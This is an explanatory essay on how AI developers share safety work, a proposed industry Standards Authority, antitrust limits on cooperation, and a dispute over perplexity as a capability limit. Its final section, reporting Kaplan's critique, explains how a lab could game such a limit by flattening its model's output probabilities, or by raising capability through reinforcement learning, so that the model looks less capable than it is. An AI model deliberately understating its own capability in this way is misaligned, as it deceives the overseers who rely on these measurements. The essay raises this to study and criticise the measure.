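Developers have most freely shared safety work that reveals little to rivals about their best models, such as HH-RLHF, Llama Guard and Petri. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard but kept its somewhat better internal version private. Publishing a tool can also improve a company's reputation, bring in outside improvements and give the company influence over how others test models.

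Companies have more reason to withhold safety work that reveals capabilities. To prove that a new safeguard is necessary, a developer may have to show what its unreleased model can do without it, which reveals to rivals how far ahead the developer is. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Some critics argue that AI companies hold back safety research for commercial reasons. The contributor who could not assess the Forum's agreement suggested that private channels might help, because a company's lawyers and press officers may be more willing to approve sharing research on extinction risk with other labs than publishing it, which risks more bad publicity. That may well be true, but academics, small developers and outside reviewers would still not see the research.

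Private sharing also has a free-rider problem. Suppose that each of the Forum's six members finds ten jailbreaks a year, and that 40% of them work on any other member's model. If everyone shares, each company receives 50 warnings, of which 20 are useful. If one company stops sharing, it still receives 20 useful warnings, while each of the others receives only 16. The company loses nothing by withholding unless the others notice and stop sharing with it. This may be one reason to keep the group small, since members of a small group can monitor each other more easily.

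Fear of regulators can also discourage companies from sharing. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to legal reporting requirements. It wants companies to share warnings and near misses through voluntary channels, and to make formal reports to government only for incidents that meet a defined threshold. The distinction is reasonable, but it also suits the Forum's members, who would decide for themselves how to handle everything below the threshold.

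### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have planned something more ambitious, an AI standards body. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US brokerage firms. He expected industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

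Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards authority with federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. A Chinese account by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

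They decided to go ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* broke the story on 24 September, citing people familiar with the plan, and gave the tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As 李 describes it, the Authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
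- spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made voluntarily
- certify independent auditors.

These agreements don't require companies to use the same guard or training data. But common tests and incident reports could make components easier to share, because they would give developers comparable evidence of how well a rival's safeguard worked.

In September, the working group still disagreed about whether the Authority should run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests models, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up. The Authority would decide which models were capable enough to need evaluation. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round, though the standards could apply to them later.

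The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch appears to have been reported by early December.

The comparison with FINRA leaves out most of what makes FINRA effective. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it by law, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The reports on the Standards Authority describe no comparable powers, so a member that disliked a test result could presumably leave.

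Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect, and he fears that the leading companies will have too much power over their competitors. Bill Gates objected that self-regulation is not enough for AI, a concern about having too little power over the companies themselves. Both critics could be right if the Authority's tests were expensive enough to burden a small developer but its founders could ignore the results.

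A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different concern, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

The defence of the plan is mainly practical. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, pointed to airlines as competitors that have long helped each other with safety. Congress is unlikely to act soon, so without a private body there may have been no common standard. The plan also seems to be more than a reaction to bad publicity. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the companies were discussing it before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for slower development and joint work on testing.

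### Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia took a different approach in July 2026 with its Open Secure AI Alliance, which shares open security tools that companies outside the alliance can also use, inspect and repair. Companies outside the Forum cannot see which jailbreaks its members have exchanged.

According to coverage of the launch, some leading labs did not join. Their absence limits what the alliance can learn about their closed models, but matters less for the tools. Nvidia also has commercial reasons to favour openness. It sells chips to companies that run open models, so it gains when those models are safe enough for businesses to use. Labs that sell access to closed models don't have the same incentive.

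The Forum has a good reason to keep new lists of jailbreaks private, because publishing them would help attackers until every developer had fixed its models. A scanner that looks for malicious code in downloaded models is better suited to open release, since publishing it helps defenders everywhere.

### How antitrust law treats joint research, standards and limits

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal without studying their effects. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. A company harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses.

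The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Congress passed it in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and standards organisations. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who sues successfully over the disclosed activities can recover only their actual losses plus interest and costs, instead of three times their losses.

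If OpenAI and Anthropic built a guard together, they could probably qualify for the Act's protection. But the Act generally doesn't cover terms that restrict what the partners research outside the venture, so a promise to delay their next models would be unlikely to be protected, even if they wrote it into the contract for the guard.

Common standards are usually legal, but companies can misuse them to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had said that plastic conduit was dangerous and recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against it. The vote kept plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code, and the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to the steel makers' conduct. A Standards Authority that set unnecessary tests for open-weight models could face a similar claim.

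The research Act protects standards organisations that are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals, but not the companies that take part in them. An Authority run by three leading developers might not qualify as such an organisation unless it gave others a real say.

Agreements to limit AI development carry the most antitrust risk. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because the law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would have to show that their agreement was different. If Congress or a regulator imposed the same limit, the risk would mostly disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law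 instead of an agreement.

Sharing safety technology has led to an antitrust case. American carmakers agreed in the 1950s to share patents on pollution controls without charging each other. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the arrangement to delay introducing the controls, and they settled without admitting it. A company that has to share every improvement has less reason to be the first to make one. AI developers that pooled all their safeguards could unintentionally weaken the same incentive.

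### Whether legal risk really deters cooperation

The Forum believes that legal uncertainty about what companies can share is an obstacle and may undermine the exchange. Its members needed a year of work with lawyers before they signed. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But at about the same time, Claims Journal judged any AI proposal unlikely to pass before the end of 2026.

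Lehane, however, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. For its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most who answered also opposed a special exemption.

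The Chamber quotes seven respondents. Two reject an exemption without asking for guidance, although one of them concedes that fear of legal risk could discourage useful cooperation. Four prefer guidance from the antitrust agencies to an exemption, and the last would accept either. Two of the seven suggest using existing procedures, in which a company describes its plan and the Justice Department or the FTC gives its view. One points to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another worries that if safety can excuse a loss of competition, companies will soon offer other social goals as excuses.

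Seven replies are too few to represent the profession, but what companies have done is consistent with them. Six competitors have been sharing jailbreaks since 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year, all without an antitrust exemption. The agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, since such information is technical and usually has little to do with prices or business plans. Most jailbreak warnings would fit that description.

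The fear of antitrust trouble looks overstated for sharing warnings, datasets and guards, though guidance would probably save lawyers some time. It is much better founded for agreements to slow down. The Banks–Schiff exemption would not change this, since it covers roughly the kinds of information sharing that the Forum already handles. A company can still slow down on its own without raising an antitrust problem. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of AI news, reports that Anthropic did so in November, when it delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement.

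### A dispute over how to measure capability

Even if the law allowed companies to agree on a limit, they would also have to agree on what to measure. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs set limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

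If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

A lower figure means better predictions. The measure is attractive because it takes little compute, doesn't need a human judge, and can keep falling after a model has solved every question in an ordinary test.

Rival companies cannot directly compare their models' perplexity figures, because the models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, and each needs 600 bits to reconstruct it. One divides the passage into 200 tokens, so it needs 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2³, or 8. The other divides it into 250 tokens, so it needs 2.4 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 5.3. The companies could avoid this problem by measuring bits per character, but they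 would also have to agree on a text that none of the models had trained on.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is, rather than better as on an ordinary benchmark. It could do this by spreading the model's probabilities more evenly. If the right token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, perplexity on such tokens rises from 1.11 to 1.67, although the model would still choose the same token.

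Kaplan also warned that the measure would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A developer close to the limit could keep improving its model this way, and the model's perplexity might hardly change.

The choice of measure also affects which company has to slow down first. A perplexity limit would constrain a company whose strength is pretraining before one that relies more on reinforcement learning, and a limit based on software tasks might do the reverse. Each company knows its own strengths better than its rivals do, so even an honest technical objection can look self-interested. An outside body could choose the measure and run the tests on private text, but the three companies that might set one up had not yet decided whether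 the Standards Authority would test models at all.
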